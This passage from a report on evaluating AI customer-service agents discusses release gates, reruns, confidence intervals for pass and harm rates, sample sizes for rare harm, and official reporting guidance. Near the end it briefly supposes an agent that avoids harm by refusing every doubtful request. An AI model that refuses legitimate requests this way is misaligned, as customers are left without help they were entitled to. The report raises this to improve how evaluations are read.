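The breakdown also contains no timeouts, because Huang and colleagues reran every interrupted attempt until one finished. That is reasonable if the server was at fault, but it can hide timeouts caused by an agent getting stuck in a loop. Suppose agents A and B each passed 60 of 100 conversations, but A timed out in 34 and B in 5. If testers reran the timeouts until they finished, and the reruns passed at the same rate as the other finished conversations, A's success rate would rise to 60/66, or 91%, and B's to 60/95, or 63%.

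### Six gates for a release

Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, turns the results of simulated conversations into a release decision. The agent has to clear six gates:

- At least 70% of simulated users achieve their goal.
- At least 70% of conversations pass.
- At most 30% of users give up.
- The agent's memory of the conversation averages at least 3.0 out of 5.
- The conversations average at least 3.5 for naturalness.
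- The simulated users average at least 4.0 for staying in character.

The recommendation is to release the agent if it clears all six, return to the previous version if the pass rate is below 60%, and otherwise hold the release for a person to review.

With separate gates, a manager gets a decision and can see which requirement the agent missed. But the last gate tests the simulated user, and the naturalness gate partly does too. None of the six gates measures harm. A different part of the framework tests single answers and requires 95% of them to be safe. That part also controls the automatic release check, while the six gates only inform people's decisions.

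Only one of 21 runs cleared all six gates, with a reported pass rate of 70% on 108 conversations. The results by type of goal add up to 76 passes (70.4%), but the published interval of 60.2% to 77.3% matches 75 passes (69.4%). With 75 passes, the run would have missed the pass-rate gate, so the recommendation depended on a single conversation.

That run was also the best of nine that day, which had an average pass rate of 63%. An agent with a true pass rate of 63% would have about a 7% chance of reaching 70% in a single independent run of this size, but nearly a 50% chance of doing so at least once in nine. Maiorano was fixing faults during this period, so some of the improvement may be real. But reruns give a weak agent extra chances to pass a gate, so a report should state how many there were.

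### The results for agents A and B

A report on agents A and B could fit in one table. Each agent had 100 conversations, so the counts are also percentages. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60 (50% to 69%) | 60 (50% to 69%) |
| Harmful intervention | 2 (0.6% to 7%) | 25 (18% to 34%) |
| Timeout | 34 (25% to 44%) | 5 (2% to 11%) |
| Insufficient help | 4 (2% to 10%) | 10 (6% to 17%) |

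The usual margin of error would put A's rate of harm between −0.7% and 4.7%, and a negative rate is impossible. The table therefore uses a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Suppose the company had decided to release an agent only if the whole interval for its success rate was at least 50% and the whole interval for its rate of harm was below 5%. B clearly fails on harm. A meets the first condition but not the second, because its true rate of harm could be as high as 7%. If A harmed 8 users in 400 conversations, its rate of harm would still be 2%, but the interval would shrink to 1.0% to 3.9%, and A would meet the second condition.

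If real customers resemble the simulated ones, a buyer expecting 10,000 conversations a month could estimate from the same row about 60 to 700 customers harmed a month with A and 1,800 to 3,400 with B. A developer would start with A's timeouts and B's harmful interventions, and would need the transcripts of both.

The intervals account for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for wrong labels. A person can easily check the two conversations with A that the judge labeled harmful, but looking for harm that the judge missed takes longer, because someone has to read a sample of the other 98.

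### Why rare harm needs more conversations

A's interval for harm is only about 6 percentage points wide, compared with 19 for its success rate, so the estimate of harm can look more precise. But the top of the harm interval is about 13 times the bottom, while the top of the success interval is only 1.4 times the bottom. To estimate a rate p to within a quarter of its own value, testers need about

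n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × 0.25²)

| True rate | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40 |
| 25% | 180 |
| 2% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 61,000 |

Comparing two versions of an agent also takes more conversations when harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that B's rate of harm has halved from 25% to 12.5%, testers need about 150 conversations with each version. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% for A, they need about 2,300 with each.

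A count of zero doesn't prove that an agent is safe, because after n conversations without harm, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n. That upper limit is 3% after 100 conversations and falls to 0.1% only after about 3,000.

Simulated conversations can be cheap enough for this. Maiorano paid $0.17 for the simulated users and the judge in a run of 108 conversations, so 3,000 would cost about $5, plus the cost of running the agent. Human review costs more, because at Maiorano's estimate of 15 minutes per conversation, one person would need 750 hours to check all 3,000. Testers can reduce the work by concentrating on risky requests, such as cancellations and refunds, but they then have to weight the results by how common such requests are, or the report will overstate the harm in ordinary use.

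### The costs of a fuller report

Each extra metric adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If testers compare two equally good agents on twelve independent metrics, each at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 46% chance of at least one false difference. Dividing the significance level by twelve brings the overall risk back below 5%, but the test then needs about 75% more conversations to detect the same real difference.

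Reporting more measures also lets a seller choose the most flattering one. B's seller could truthfully advertise that 95% of B's conversations finish in time, and A's seller could advertise that 98% of A's do no harm. The Inquesto results allow a similar choice, since a different severity limit would put Claude Haiku 4.5 first.

Testers can prevent much of this by naming the main measure and its limits before the test and publishing every other result, favourable or not. For A and B, the main measure could be the success rate, with a maximum rate of harm as a condition for release. The other rows would then help developers look for causes but wouldn't count as evidence that one agent is better. Baali and Raj do part of this by keeping the rules the same within each version of their score, so no one can change the severity limit after seeing a result, although someone still had to choose that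 limit.

A report must also show any limit on harm next to the success rate, because an agent can avoid harm by doing nothing. If B's developers made it refuse every doubtful request, its harmful interventions might become cases of insufficient help. That could be an improvement for customers, but the report should show it as a change in how the agent fails.

Length is easier to deal with. A report can begin with the success rate and the rate of harm, which gives a manager who reads only the first line one more number to consider than before. A table like the one for A and B can follow, and the transcripts can go in an appendix for developers.

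### Official guidance in 2026

Official advice supports parts of this format. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and method, the exact system tested, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, such as 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100. ISED suggests giving different readers different levels of detail and warns that rigid formats can encourage gaming.

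In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a guide for technical staff that could also help buyers of AI systems. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The comment draws on the twelve-metric profile and recommends that NIST add worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failures by severity. For agents A and B, that would mean publishing the row for harm.

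*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to measure its parts separately. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, Britain and the EU. It formally excludes tests of agents, though the network says many of its practices also apply to them, and it does not cover how to interpret results.
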